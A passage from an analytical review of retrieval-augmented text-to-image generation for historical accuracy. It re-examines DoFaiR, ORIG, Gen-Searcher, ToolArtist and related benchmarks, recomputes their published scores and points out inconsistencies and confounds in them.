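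In the step-by-step version, GPT-4o reasoned about how to satisfy a request for diversity, and accuracy was only one consideration. In Fact-Augmented Intervention, the historical question is a separate step, and the published prompts for it don't mention diversity. Some of the benefit may come from this separation rather than from the lookup.

### The DALL-E 3 results

These are the scores for involved-group accuracy, in percent:

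| Prompt | Race, short instruction | Race, conditional instruction | Gender, short instruction | Gender, conditional instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no instruction | 64.90 | 64.90 | 78.36 | 78.36 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.63 | 56.39 | 71.68 | 69.72 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 64.81 | 62.92 | 70.00 | 71.83 |
| + recalled facts | 66.09 | 60.89 | 80.22 | 78.08 |
| + retrieved facts | 68.55 | 69.46 | 77.50 | 79.25 |

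For race, adding retrieved facts gave the highest accuracy with both instructions. It recovered the accuracy lost to the diversity instruction and raised it a few points above the plain prompt. The improvement of more than 22 percent claimed in the paper's introduction is relative and corresponds to gains of 12 and 13 percentage points.

Step-by-step reasoning did better on race than the treaty example suggests. Without any documents, it achieved half of retrieval's gain with the conditional instruction and about two-thirds with the short one. Retrieved facts added between 4 and 7 points over reasoning alone.

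For gender, reasoning barely helped, while recalled facts did about as well as retrieved ones. Recalled facts were ahead by 2.7 points with the short instruction and behind by 1.2 with the conditional one. The published table has no error ranges, but differences this small between samples of about a hundred pictures could easily be chance. Recall plausibly does well here because a language model can identify the officers of an eighteenth-century navy as men without an article, whereas it may not have learned the racial makeup of a colonial militia.

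The race scores can also be used to work out which kind of mistake the retrieved facts reduced. If the formulas apply as printed, accuracy gives the sum of wrongly shown and missing groups in the average picture, and divergence gives the difference between them. By this calculation, a plain prompt produced about 1.9 groups that weren't in the record and missed 0.6 that were. The conditional diversity instruction raised the false groups to 2.6 and lowered the missing ones to 0.4. Adding retrieved facts brought these to 1.6 and 0.6. So the facts mostly stopped DALL-E 3 from showing groups that weren't in the record, and on balance didn't help it include groups that a plain prompt left out.

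The diversity instruction sometimes improved accuracy. For race, it increased the number of groups shown in 54.7 percent of cases. In 34.9 percent of all cases the picture became more diverse but less accurate, while in 12.3 percent it became both more diverse and more accurate, presumably because the real group had been mixed. In 26.3 percent of cases the picture showed fewer groups after the instruction, which shows how much two pictures from the same model can vary.

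### How good is 69 percent?

The apparent improvement to 69.46 percent accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of a generator that uses no historical information, such as one that draws only white people for every event on every continent.

According to the published counts, white people were present in 383 of the 600 race entries, and the other six categories appear 970 times in total. The all-white generator would be correct on the white category 383 times. It never draws the other six, so it would be correct whenever they are absent, which is 6 × 600 − 970 = 2,630 times. That makes 3,013 correct out of 4,200, or 71.7 percent, which is higher than any of DALL-E 3's race scores in the table. On the largest group it would score 80.7 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for the best version with retrieved facts.

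Nobody would want to use such a generator, because it would be wrong about every event in which no white people took part. But the comparison shows that a model can score higher on involved-group accuracy by drawing fewer groups, so some of the gain from retrieved facts may come from long, specific prompts making the pictures more uniform. The scores would be easier to interpret if Wan and colleagues had included a simple baseline like this one.

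Some of the remaining errors probably come from FairFace, not DALL-E 3. One misread face is enough to add a group to a picture. If FairFace misreads 5 percent of faces, independently of each other, the chance of at least one mistake among eight faces is 34 percent. If it misreads 20 percent, the chance is 83 percent.

Both rates are realistic, depending on the test. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 80.5 percent for FairFace on photographs sorted into five racial classes. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), FairFace reached 97 percent on gender and about 90 percent on race after the researchers merged its seven racial classes into four.

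FairFace's best accuracy figures come from generated pictures. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a test on groups of two to four people meant to share the same race and gender, in which FairFace agreed with the prompt on race 95 to 96 percent of the time. This test is probably easy because a model asked for "three Black women" tends to draw faces that are typical of the category. DoFaiR uses all seven classes, including pairs that are hard to tell apart by eye, such as East Asian and Southeast Asian. FairFace's error rate is therefore likely to be higher there, and even a perfect picture of eight people would often lose points.

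### Numbers that don't add up

The most quoted result is that diversity instructions increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66 percent, which is the average of four relative changes for DALL-E 3. Divergence rose from 18.98 percent to 28.44 and 31.01 percent for race (increases of 50 and 63 percent), and from 5.22 percent to 21.33 and 21.13 percent for gender (increases of 309 and 305 percent).

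The gender results pull the average up because they start from such a small number. For race alone, the average increase is 57 percent. Gender still increases more in percentage points, by about 16 compared with 9 and 12 for race, so the effect is real but much less dramatic than "181.66 percent" suggests. The 11.03 percent figure for lost accuracy is also supposed to be an average, but the four changes average 11.35 percent. The published figure is the result for one of them, gender with the conditional instruction.

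With the short gender instruction, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 have identical results on all four scores, to two decimal places, in both the preprint and the conference proceedings. Two different models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so one model's row is probably a copying error.

The duplicated row looks more like DALL-E 3's than Stable Diffusion's, so the main results may well be unaffected. Each gender score moves in steps of half a picture, so a given set of percentages fits only certain numbers of pictures. The duplicated row fits 143 pictures. Stable Diffusion's other gender rows fit 156 and 155, the full set or close to it, while DALL-E 3's plain-prompt row fits 134.

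The same arithmetic raises a bigger concern, which is that about a third of the pictures made with retrieved facts seem to be missing, assuming one picture per entry. The gender scores fit 100 pictures for one instruction and at most 106 for the other, but the benchmark has 156 gender entries. Perhaps DALL-E 3 refused some prompts, or FairFace found no faces. The published account doesn't give the number of pictures for each condition, so readers can't tell whether the missing ones were harder than average, which would make the comparison favor retrieval.

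The published gender counts have men present in 158 of 156 entries, which is impossible. They also imply an average of about 1.7 genders per entry. At that average, divergence could be only about 13 percent even if every picture showed both men and women, or a little more if some pictures were missing. Yet divergence exceeds 20 percent in several conditions. Either the counts are wrong or the researchers calculated divergence differently from the formula they printed. Until someone reruns the published data, the race results are safer to rely on.

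### Limits of the comparison

The retrieval test favored the system because Wan and colleagues used Wikipedia both to label the entries and to supply the facts. Both steps also used the same method to write queries and the same language model to read the results. Because the researchers had dropped entries without evidence, the system was never tested on an event for which Wikipedia lacked the relevant facts.

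The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a lookup would succeed on ordinary requests. It is a fairer test of the next step, whether the picture reflects a fact the system has already found. DALL-E 3's pictures did so only partly. The prompt contained nearly the same demographic information used to score the pictures, but they still showed an average of about 1.6 racial groups each that weren't in that information. Misclassification by FairFace accounts for some of those.

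A more practical gap is that no version adds facts to a prompt without a diversity instruction. A company could switch the instruction off for documented groups, and would then need to know whether adding facts improves on a plain prompt. The published results only show that an instruction plus facts beats a plain prompt on race. Facts alone would probably do at least as well, since nothing in the prompt would contradict them, but nobody measured it.

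The versions with facts also use much longer prompts, which may affect the results because DALL-E 3 passes every prompt through OpenAI's automatic rewriting. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examines models that interpret prompts with a built-in language model, and finds that the hidden instructions given to that language model affect the demographics of the pictures. If OpenAI's rewriter tends to add people of varied races to short prompts and leaves detailed ones alone, a long paragraph on any subject might have reduced the number of false groups. The step-by-step version partly controls for this because its prompts are also long. A better control would add a paragraph of the same length about something unrelated to demographics, such as the furniture.

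The comparison between recalled and retrieved facts doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval either. Only the prompt for retrieved facts includes an instruction to think step by step, which could explain some of the difference in GPT-4o's results.

All of these results come from one image model. Wan and colleagues also tried the longer prompts on Stable Diffusion, but the images had distorted features and unnatural colors, and FairFace had trouble detecting faces in them. They suspected that the model couldn't handle long text, and stopped testing it.

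### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the image models of 2025 and 2026. These models follow long prompts much better than Stable Diffusion 2 did, which should help. But how they depict people has also changed, in ways that depend on the request.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 with prompts that didn't specify race. A classifier labelled more than 96 percent of the 3,200 generated people as white. By contrast, most of the software teams that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 generated for *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) had a mix of skin tones. The pictures of groups were more diverse than those of individuals.

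DoFaiR's prompts are for images of groups. If the same pattern holds for historical subjects, a current model might show the signers of the Constitution as a diverse group even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Or it might have learned to treat historical prompts differently after the Gemini episode. How much adding facts helps depends on which of these is true, so the 2024 figures can't be assumed to apply to current models.

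*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) builds on Wan and colleagues' work and separates requests that need accuracy from requests that need diversity. It tested four image models on both kinds and derived a mathematical limit on how well a model can do on factuality and fairness at once. That limit matters most for a system that treats every request alike, since a system that can tell the two kinds apart has less reason to trade factuality against fairness.

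*FairImagen* (2025) describes a method for making generated people more diverse, and includes a test on roles its researchers considered historically male. For a blacksmith, both their method and a rival called FairPrompt produced more women, which they acknowledge is "contradicting historical facts". But they had no record to check this against. Widows sometimes ran forges, so the right number of women for a trade practised over many centuries is small but not zero.

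The lack of records is a problem for anyone who wants to extend DoFaiR. *Synthetic History* (2025) compares generated pictures of everyday activities in different periods with the demographics one would expect. Its researchers concluded that they couldn't establish a reliable factual baseline across so many cultures and periods, so they used a language model's estimates instead. The standard of correctness is then a model's stored knowledge, and a system that relies on recalled facts could score well by making the same mistakes as the estimator.

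Measures of factual accuracy in pictures have meanwhile broadened. *FAGER* (2026), for example, checks whether a picture shows the right object with the right attributes and fine details. It could detect the wrong uniform on a soldier, which DoFaiR would not, but it isn't designed to measure the composition of a group.

### A knowledge graph with a different aim

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) resembles Fact-Augmented Intervention in method. It retrieves structured knowledge, has a language model rewrite the prompt with it, and sends the result to an unmodified image model. But the knowledge it retrieves isn't about who was present at any place or event.

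This knowledge graph has about 1,200 triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Some record stereotypes about occupations and demographic groups, and others record the reverse of each stereotype. The rest link cultures to things such as clothing and customs. None gives the demographic composition of a real group, past or present.

For each prompt, the system retrieves the five closest triples and GPT-4o writes a new version. GPT-4o also scores the new version for bias and inclusiveness. The system accepts it if the score is at least 0.75 and the text is similar enough to the original. Otherwise, it tries again, up to five times. If the last attempt also fails, the system uses it anyway.

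What counts as success is clearest from the fairness loss:

loss = sum over categories of *p* × ln(*n* × *p*)

Here *p* is the share of generated people in a category and *n* is the number of categories. The loss is zero when every category has the same share, so the target for FairFace's seven races is 14.3 percent each. A correct picture of the Constitution's signers has *p* = 1 for white and a loss of ln 7, or 1.95, the maximum.

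That target is defensible for "a doctor", the kind of prompt the method is for. The test used 100 prompts about 50 present-day occupations from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list. The Bureau also publishes the demographics of many of these occupations, but the method doesn't use those figures. It keeps demographics that the prompt states explicitly, so "a female nurse" remains female. "The Founding Fathers" contains no explicit racial term, so nothing in the method would preserve the founders' race.

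The method has mixed results even by its own standard. On an older version of Stable Diffusion, it greatly reduced the imbalance between races. In the comparison of eight image models, the racial imbalance worsened on both Gemini models and both OpenAI models. The two OpenAI models, GPT-Image-1 and GPT-5-image, have identical results in every cell, so they may be one set of results. For Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers suggest that built-in safety and diversity filters may partly conflict with the rewritten prompts. They also acknowledge that they never tested GPT-4o's rewriting without the graph, so it's unclear how much the graph contributes.

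Retrieved cultural knowledge can also produce its own stereotypes if the system doesn't check whether it belongs in the scene. In one published example, the original prompt asks for a close-up of smiling doctors. The rewritten prompt includes Korean specialists in traditional hanbok and Greek practitioners dressed for a graduation ceremony, with some of the doctors debating a North Korean talk show.

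The method could still be useful with documented shares, *q*, as the target instead of equal ones. The loss would then be the sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*). If the record of a historical group contains no women, *q* is zero for women, and a single face misclassified as a woman's makes the loss infinite. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between *p* and *q*, avoids this problem. If a workforce was 10 percent women and the generated workers are 30 percent women, the distance is 0.2.

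### Spreading the shares over many pictures

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses that distance to compare the output of three current models with US census data, generating 100 pictures for each prompt. Flux Schnell (0.310) and Imagen-4 Fast (0.312) came closest to the census, but about 31 in every 100 people pictured would still need to belong to a different group to match it. The data is present-day, but the method would suit historical populations whose demographic shares are known better than DoFaiR's single pictures, because a batch of 100 can show a minority of 10 percent.

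A system that has the demographic shares could also try to match them directly. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a language model supplies the demographic breakdown for a prompt such as "a doctor", along with sources and a confidence score. It then splits the prompt into versions like "a doctor who is Asian", in proportion to the figures. If the prompt has no known statistics, as with "a happy person", the model must return a confidence of zero and no data.

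That last rule would be valuable for historical groups too. A language model can attach a plausible source to a number it has misremembered, so the system should take a historical population's demographic shares from a document it has retrieved.

It also shouldn't ask the language model to do the sampling. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that language models struggle to draw at random from a stated distribution. In one of its tests, which is almost exactly this task, the model has to write a prompt about a person in a coat, with gender and race drawn according to census shares.

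Ordinary code does this easily. Suppose a publisher wants 40 pictures of eight workers each, from the workforce that was 10 percent women. Of the 320 people, 32 should be women. Drawing each person at random would usually give between 21 and 43. A program can get exactly 32 by assigning that many places to women, shuffling all the places among the pictures, and writing the resulting numbers into each prompt. Some prompts will then specify eight men and others two or three women, and each picture will be a plausible sample of the workforce.

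## Searching the web for text and pictures in several rounds

Some searches depend on the results of earlier ones. For the Anglo-Siamese Treaty of 1909, Fact-Augmented Intervention retrieved the names of the two signers from Wikipedia but did not search further. Drawing the two men recognizably would take a second search for their portraits, which requires knowing their names. Finding what a Siamese prince wore to an official signing might take a third.

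Several systems now search in rounds like this for both pictures and text. They generate better images, but the gains are smaller and less consistent on the tests most closely related to history than in the main reported results.

### How ORIG works

*Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation*, from October 2025, describes a system called ORIG. It leaves the image model unchanged and has a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-5, run the searches. For the treaty (my illustration, not a published example of the system's work), the steps might go like this:

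1. ORIG runs a quick search on the prompt itself, so that the language model knows roughly what the treaty was before it plans anything.
2. The language model compares the prompt with what it has found and writes sub-questions about the gaps, such as "Who signed?" It turns these into text queries or image queries, depending on which kind of source would answer them, with one to five queries in a round.
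3. The text queries go to Google Search and the image queries to Google's image search. ORIG keeps up to five usable pictures for each image query.
4. It filters the results. The text has to fit both the prompt and the findings so far. The pictures then have to fit that text as well, so a portrait of some other Paget should drop out here.
5. It judges whether it can now answer the sub-questions. If it can't, it returns to step 2 with the new information, such as the signers' names.
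6. It picks out the facts that would be visible in a picture, removes duplicate images, notes which parts of the remaining ones matter, and writes the final prompt. The image model receives this prompt along with the images.

Steps 4 and 5 can fail without any sign of trouble. The filter in step 4 compares new results with earlier ones, so if the first page was wrong, the filter may discard a correct page found later as inconsistent. Step 5 checks only the sub-questions that the language model generated. If none of them covers who else was in the room, the evidence can pass as sufficient without that information, which may be the most important detail for a picture of a group.

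### The FIG-Eval benchmark

ORIG's developers tested it on FIG-Eval, a benchmark they built. Five annotators wrote 1,132 prompts in ten classes, including animals, landmarks, products and people, and collected about eight reference texts or pictures for each. They removed unclear and trivial prompts, tried the rest on models without retrieval, and discarded those that the models got entirely right. That left 514 prompts, 52 of them about people.

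The benchmark consists of prompts that models fail, so its baseline scores don't show how often a generator gets an ordinary request wrong. Its People class isn't limited to historical figures.

The annotators then wrote 4,093 true-or-false questions about what a correct picture would show. One prompt is for a picture of two robots, Tesla's Optimus and Unitree's G1, shaking hands. The references list their heights as 173 and 127 centimeters, so a suitable question could be whether Optimus is clearly taller. The right answer to every question is "true". GPT-5 judges each picture, and the picture's score is the share of its questions that GPT-5 answers "true".

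To check the judge, five people answered the same questions for pictures from 200 of the prompts. Averaged by class, their scores and GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.93. That sounds reassuring, but a correlation can't detect a judge that is too generous by a constant rate. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly answers "true" for a share *b* of the details that are missing. A true score *s* then becomes

reported score = *s* + *b* × (1 − *s*)

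This is a straight line, so the correlation with the true scores would still be perfect. With *b* at 0.1, a true score of 40 percent would come out as 46 percent. The check therefore supports comparisons between systems better than it supports the percentages themselves.

In the main experiment, GPT-5 both ran the searches and judged the pictures, so it may have scored pictures made from its own prompts too highly. But search also raised the scores when a different language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ran it, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

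### What the search added

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Gemini" is Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, the Google model also known as Nano Banana. GPT-5 wrote the prompts in the middle four rows.

| What the image model received | All classes, Gemini | People, Gemini | People, GPT-Image-1 | People, Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plain prompt | 34.6 | 22.3 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| A prompt expanded from stored knowledge | 41.4 | 30.7 | 30.0 | 26.4 |
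| ORIG, pictures only | 46.2 | 35.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 |
| ORIG, text only | 46.9 | 35.0 | 34.1 | 27.3 |
| ORIG, both | 51.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 29.7 |
| Evidence chosen by people (oracle condition) | 81.8 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 73.4 |

About two-fifths of Gemini's improvement came without search. Having GPT-5 expand the prompt from its stored knowledge raised accuracy by 6.8 points overall, and searching added another 10.0. In the People class, expansion added 8.4 points and searching 11.3. With only 52 prompts, the People scores could easily be off by several points, but the pattern is nearly the same for GPT-Image-1.

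Qwen-Image, an open model, gained only 3.3 points from searching in the People class, although it came close to the other two models with the oracle evidence. Perhaps a weaker image model has more trouble with evidence that is incomplete or partly irrelevant.

In the results table of *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation*, retrieving pictures alone gained an average of 12.7 points over the plain prompt for the People class (13.6, 13.7 and 10.8 for the three image models). Retrieving text alone gained 12.4, so there is no real difference between the two. Using both gained 17.8, which suggests that pictures and text supply different facts. The paper reports a gain of 20.7 points from pictures alone and concludes that they are especially useful for this class, but its table doesn't support either claim.

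ORIG's accuracy depends heavily on the language model that runs the search. With Gemini, accuracy fell from 51.4 to 41.6 percent when Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced GPT-5, about the same as the 41.4 percent that GPT-5 reached without searching. A developer with a weak language model might therefore gain as much from replacing it as from adding a search.

The benefit also depends on the subject. Compared with a prompt expanded from stored knowledge, search raised accuracy by 22.4 points for products but left it almost unchanged for culture, at 50.5 percent versus 50.7. I expect the results for well-known history to be closer to those for culture than to those for products, because the facts about a famous event have usually been online for years, whereas new products appear after a model's training ends.

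On the history questions in I-HallA, an older benchmark that also covers science, ORIG raised Gemini's score only from 80.6 to 83.4 percent and GPT-Image-1's from 79.6 to 82.2 percent. ORIG's developers think the models had already learned most of the facts. A search would be more useful for an obscure regiment, if any source describes it.

### How many rounds are worth it

ORIG normally decides when to stop searching. Its developers also ran it with a fixed number of rounds after the initial quick search, using Gemini to make the pictures. Retrieval accuracy here is the share of reference facts that the retrieved material contained.

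| Rounds | Retrieval accuracy | Reference pictures per prompt | Picture accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 1.6 | 50.3% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 2.3 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 2.8 | 50.9% |
| ORIG decides | 74.7% | 2.1 | 51.4% |

A third round of searching found slightly more of the facts but made the pictures slightly worse. The developers suggest the pictures got worse because the longer prompts contained minor details that the image model couldn't show and the extra reference pictures brought in irrelevant objects. The fall of half a point on 514 prompts could also be chance, but there is no sign that a third round improves the pictures.

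The first round of search accounted for 8.9 of the 10.0 points that search added, and the later rounds together added about one. Later rounds may matter more for a request like the treaty, where the second query depends on the first answer, but the averages combine those prompts with ones where a single round finds everything.

Cleaning up the results improved picture accuracy more than searching again did. Accuracy fell 4.0 points to 47.4 percent without the filter in step 4, and 4.6 points to 46.8 percent without the later selection of visible facts. (The paper gives these drops as 2.8 and 3.4 points, which doesn't match its own scores.) Skipping the initial quick search lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

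More detail in the prompt can help when it describes something the image model can draw. In one example, GPT-Image-1 drew a Qin Dynasty emperor in his carriage more accurately as the description became more specific. In another, it repeatedly failed to draw a bombardier beetle attacking an enemy by spraying chemicals from its rear, even with an explicit description and a correct reference picture.

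### Training a model to search

ORIG's language model follows written instructions and was not specially trained to search for image evidence. Three systems from 2026 add that training, and they differ mainly in how closely they connect the search to image generation.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-Searcher*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search for text, search for pictures and read web pages. Once it has enough information, it writes a prompt and selects reference images for a separate image model, which they left unchanged.

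Nearly all the training examples came from other models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote prompts in about 20 categories, including history, politics and celebrities, and carried out the searches. Nano Banana Pro drew the target pictures. After another model filtered out the poor examples, Feng and colleagues trained the new model to imitate about 10,000 of those left and used 6,000 for a second stage of training by trial and error. They checked a further 630 by hand and made them into a benchmark, KnowGen. The training treated Nano Banana Pro's pictures of historical scenes as correct, so any mistake the filter missed would have become part of the new model's standard.

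In the second stage, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. A judge gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Feng and colleagues based half the reward on the quality of the finished picture and half on the text of the prompt, which GPT-4.1 scored for whether it contained enough correct information. They included the prompt because they found that the image model could spoil a picture even when the search had gone well. If two attempts both end in a poor picture worth 0.2, but one has a complete prompt worth 1.0 and the other a partial one worth 0.5, the rewards are 0.60 and 0.35, so training still favors the better search.

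On KnowGen, the open model Qwen-Image scored 15.0 out of 100 by itself and 31.5 with the trained searcher. An untrained searcher already raised the score to 22.9, nearly half of the total gain. Training the searcher to imitate the examples raised it to 28.2, and training by trial and error raised it to 31.5. Nano Banana Pro, which can already search for text, improved only from 50.4 to 53.3. Its improvement came from showing things more accurately, while its accuracy on written text hardly changed.

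Feng and colleagues also show a failure in a scene with several characters. The search had found the right information, but Qwen-Image couldn't keep all of the characters' details correct. The same difficulty would arise with historical groups, such as the signers of a treaty.

In *Unify-Agent*, Chen, Shou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model both searches and draws. The model always identifies what it doesn't know first, then searches for text, then searches for pictures, then writes a new description, and finally draws from that description and two selected pictures. They trained it on 143,000 examples in which Claude Opus 4.6 had done the searching.

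The system rewrites the description because raw search results can make its output worse. In a preliminary test on 200 prompts, adding background text and two correct pictures to the prompt worked slightly less well than adding the pictures alone. When Chen and colleagues removed the rewriting step from the finished system, its score on their own benchmark, FactIP, fell from 73.2 to 62.9. The underlying model scored 50.9 with no search or extra training.

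Pictures helped more here than they did for people in FIG-Eval. Removing the image search lowered the FactIP score by 17.0 points, and removing the text search lowered it by 7.8. FactIP covers celebrities, fictional characters, mascots, landmarks and similar subjects, and its most important criterion is whether the result resembles a reference picture.

### ToolArtist

Zhao and colleagues removed the fixed order, since their ToolArtist decides for itself when to search and when to draw.

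A teacher model produced ToolArtist's training sessions by working through prompts with text search, image search and one of Google's image generators. Zhao and colleagues then rewrote each session to remove the outside generator and present the picture as the model's own output. About 19 percent of the sessions concern geography or architecture, and 12 percent concern history.

The trial-and-error stage again has two equally weighted rewards. The intent reward depends on whether an ideal image generator could draw the right picture from the final description. The quality reward depends on the picture itself, with 40 percent for visual correctness, 40 percent for the accuracy of any writing in it, and 10 percent each for following the request and for looking good. The model also receives a penalty if it never draws anything, since it can choose its actions and might otherwise keep searching.

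Neither reward requires a comparison with historical documents. If a web page gives the wrong uniform and the description repeats it, the intent reward could still be high.

ToolArtist receives each retrieved picture with a short summary of the page it came from. These summaries seem especially useful for real people, because a portrait of the wrong man can be clear and from the right decade, and often the accompanying text is the only evidence of whom it shows. Without the summaries, ToolArtist's score on the WISE benchmark fell from 0.79 to 0.61.

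### Scores on WISE and WorldGenBench

All three systems have scores on two benchmarks that other researchers designed. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 prompts on cultural common sense, time and space, and natural science. Some require the model to infer what to draw, such as a violin for "Einstein's favorite musical instrument".

*WorldGenBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals more closely with historical pictures. Its Humanities set has 732 prompts, three for each of 244 countries and regions, and the published examples describe a scene at a particular place and date. GPT-4o drafted the prompts and a checklist of about ten visible details for each, and people reviewed them. The score is the percentage of these details that a judge finds in the picture. For a prompt about a farmer in Afghanistan's Bamiyan Valley in late 2001, the details include traditional Hazara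 dress and the damaged niches where the giant Buddhas had stood until that year.

These are the published scores for the three systems and for some models without added search:

| System | WISE (maximum 1) | WorldGenBench Humanities (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolArtist | 0.79 | 22.10 |
| Emu3.5, the model it started from | 0.49 | 13.17 |
| Gen-Searcher with Qwen-Image | 0.77 | 13.66 |
| Qwen-Image alone | 0.62 | 21.76 |
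| Unify-Agent | 0.77 | 15.58 |
| Bagel, the model it started from | 0.52 | 10.47 |
| Bagel, reasoning before it draws | 0.70 | 12.09 |
| Nano Banana | 0.89 | 29.67 |

On WISE, each search system scored much higher than its underlying model, but the Bagel rows show that search may not be the main reason. Reasoning before drawing, with no search, accounts for 0.18 of the 0.25 points between Bagel and Unify-Agent. That makes sense for prompts like the violin, where the model may already have the fact and only need to recall it.

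The WorldGenBench results are less favorable. ToolArtist scored much higher than Emu3.5, but it beat Qwen-Image, which did no searching, by only 0.34 points. If scores for single pictures have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the average of 732 pictures has a standard error of about 0.7, so the two are effectively tied. Zhao and colleagues don't report a version of ToolArtist with the same training and the search turned off, so some of its gain over Emu3.5 may come from learning to write better descriptions.

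Gen-Searcher's result is more surprising, because adding it to Qwen-Image apparently lowered the score by eight points. This may be partly because Feng and colleagues switch to Qwen-Image's editing version whenever there are reference pictures. A searcher may also concentrate on the main subject, while these checklists include many background details like vegetation and building materials. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss the drop, but it fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that searching can make a picture worse.

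The choice of judge also affects these scores. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of ten human raters on 50 prompts and found a correlation of 0.88. But when they scored the same pictures with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Midjourney v6 got 12.3 from one and 25.4 from the other, and Stable Diffusion XL got 10.6 and 1.6. I wouldn't rely on small differences between systems here.

Nano Banana still scores well above ToolArtist on both benchmarks without any of this searching, but it showed fewer than a third of the expected details in the Humanities scenes. Even a strong image model evidently misses many details that a search could find, though these results don't yet show that current search systems can supply them.

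### A street in Whitechapel

One of ToolArtist's published examples is a scene in Whitechapel, East London, in November 1889, a year after the Jack the Ripper murders. A working woman walks home through the fog, past gas lamps and crowded lodgings.

ToolArtist's picture showed six of the ten details on the checklist: cobblestones, a patched dark dress, brick apartment houses, cast-iron gas lamps, brownish smoke and soot-blackened walls. It missed the newspaper boys, the police patrol, the horse manure and rubbish in the street, and the faded curtains. The pictures from Unify-Agent and Gen-Searcher each showed three of the details: the cobblestones, houses and lamps.

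Zhao and colleagues chose this example from the cases where ToolArtist did best against both rivals. The example scored 60, almost three times the system's average of 22. Another selected case was a shipment of saltpeter at the Chilean port of Antofagasta in 1891. The picture had a steamship and suitable workers' clothes but no sacks of white saltpeter, the scene's main subject.

The checklist isn't entirely reliable either. It lists "sirens and batons" as the Whitechapel police's equipment, but London police officers of the 1880s carried whistles. Perhaps "sirens" is a mistranslation. A picture with the correct equipment could lose the point if the judge took the word literally.

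More importantly, these benchmarks test objects, dress and settings much more than the composition of groups. FIG-Eval's questions cover things like color, size, number, position and the order of events. In the Whitechapel checklist, the only items about people cover their clothes, jobs and equipment. By 1889 the district had a large population of Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe, alongside English and Irish families. A picture could leave out the Jewish immigrants and still score ten out of ten. A checklist item about shop signs in Yiddish would at least test whether the system had found information on who lived there.

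## Using retrieved pictures as references

A search that finds portraits of a treaty's signers is useful only if the generator can take in pictures as well as words. Some systems feed the retrieved picture into every step of generation, and others attach it to the prompt. A more recent approach takes small pieces from millions of pictures during generation. Retrieved pictures clearly help with rare animals and foods. Depicting people raises a further problem, because a portrait shows one individual, and a handful of portraits can determine the faces of a whole crowd.

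### Steering each step of generation

In 2022, several groups began giving retrieved pictures to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Re-Imagen* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended Google's Imagen, which had trouble with uncommon subjects such as the Chortai, a breed of dog.

Re-Imagen searches a database of captioned pictures for the few whose captions best match the prompt. The part of the network that encodes the unfinished picture also encodes each match. An attention layer then picks out the matches' features most relevant to the unfinished picture, and the rest of the network uses them to estimate the noise.

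The usual formula for combining noise estimates only strengthens the prompt. Re-Imagen also has to balance the prompt against the references, so it has two versions:

stronger prompt = (references only) + *w* × [(both) − (references only)]

stronger references = (prompt only) + *w* × [(both) − (prompt only)]

At each step it uses the stronger-prompt version with probability *η* and the stronger-references version otherwise. With a lower *η*, the subject looks more like the references but the picture follows the prompt less closely. An *η* of about 0.5 gave the best balance. For a prompt like "George Washington ice-skating", a very low *η* might produce a good likeness of him standing in his usual portrait pose.

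Human raters judged whether each picture matched both the prompt and the real appearance of its subject. Re-Imagen raised the success rate from 28 to 80 percent for dog breeds, from 27 to 82 percent for landmarks, and from 10 to 54 percent for animated characters. These figures are slightly inflated because the raters scored the best of four pictures. More importantly, the test gave Re-Imagen the correct reference for every prompt, so it shows that the model can use a good reference but doesn't measure how often a search would find one.

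The test included no real people. Animated characters, the closest thing to them, scored lowest. Chen, Hu and colleagues also report that the stage that enlarges the picture lost some of the references' fine detail. That loss would matter more for a face than for food. Using up to four references instead of one made the subjects much more faithful, so it is probably worth retrieving several portraits of a person when they exist.

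### Attaching the picture to the prompt

Re-Imagen needed extra training before it could use references. Many later models already accept pictures as input, so a system can attach the pictures it finds. *ImageRAG* (Shalev-Arkushin, Gal and colleagues, 2025) did this with three existing models, without retraining them.

ImageRAG first generates a draft image from the prompt alone. A vision-language model, usually GPT in the paper's tests, checks whether the draft matches the prompt. If it doesn't, the model lists what is missing and writes a detailed caption for a picture of each missing thing. The system compares these captions with 350,000 stored pictures, retrieves the closest ones, and generates the image again with a prompt of the form "According to these examples of …, generate …".

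With retrieved pictures as references, a GPT-based score out of 1 on wildlife species rose from 0.07 to 0.56 for OmniGen, from 0.07 to 0.31 for FLUX, and from 0.51 to 0.70 for SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The pictures themselves seem to have caused the gains, because OmniGen's results on two other datasets hardly changed when GPT rewrote prompts to describe the rare subject in ordinary words without attaching a picture.

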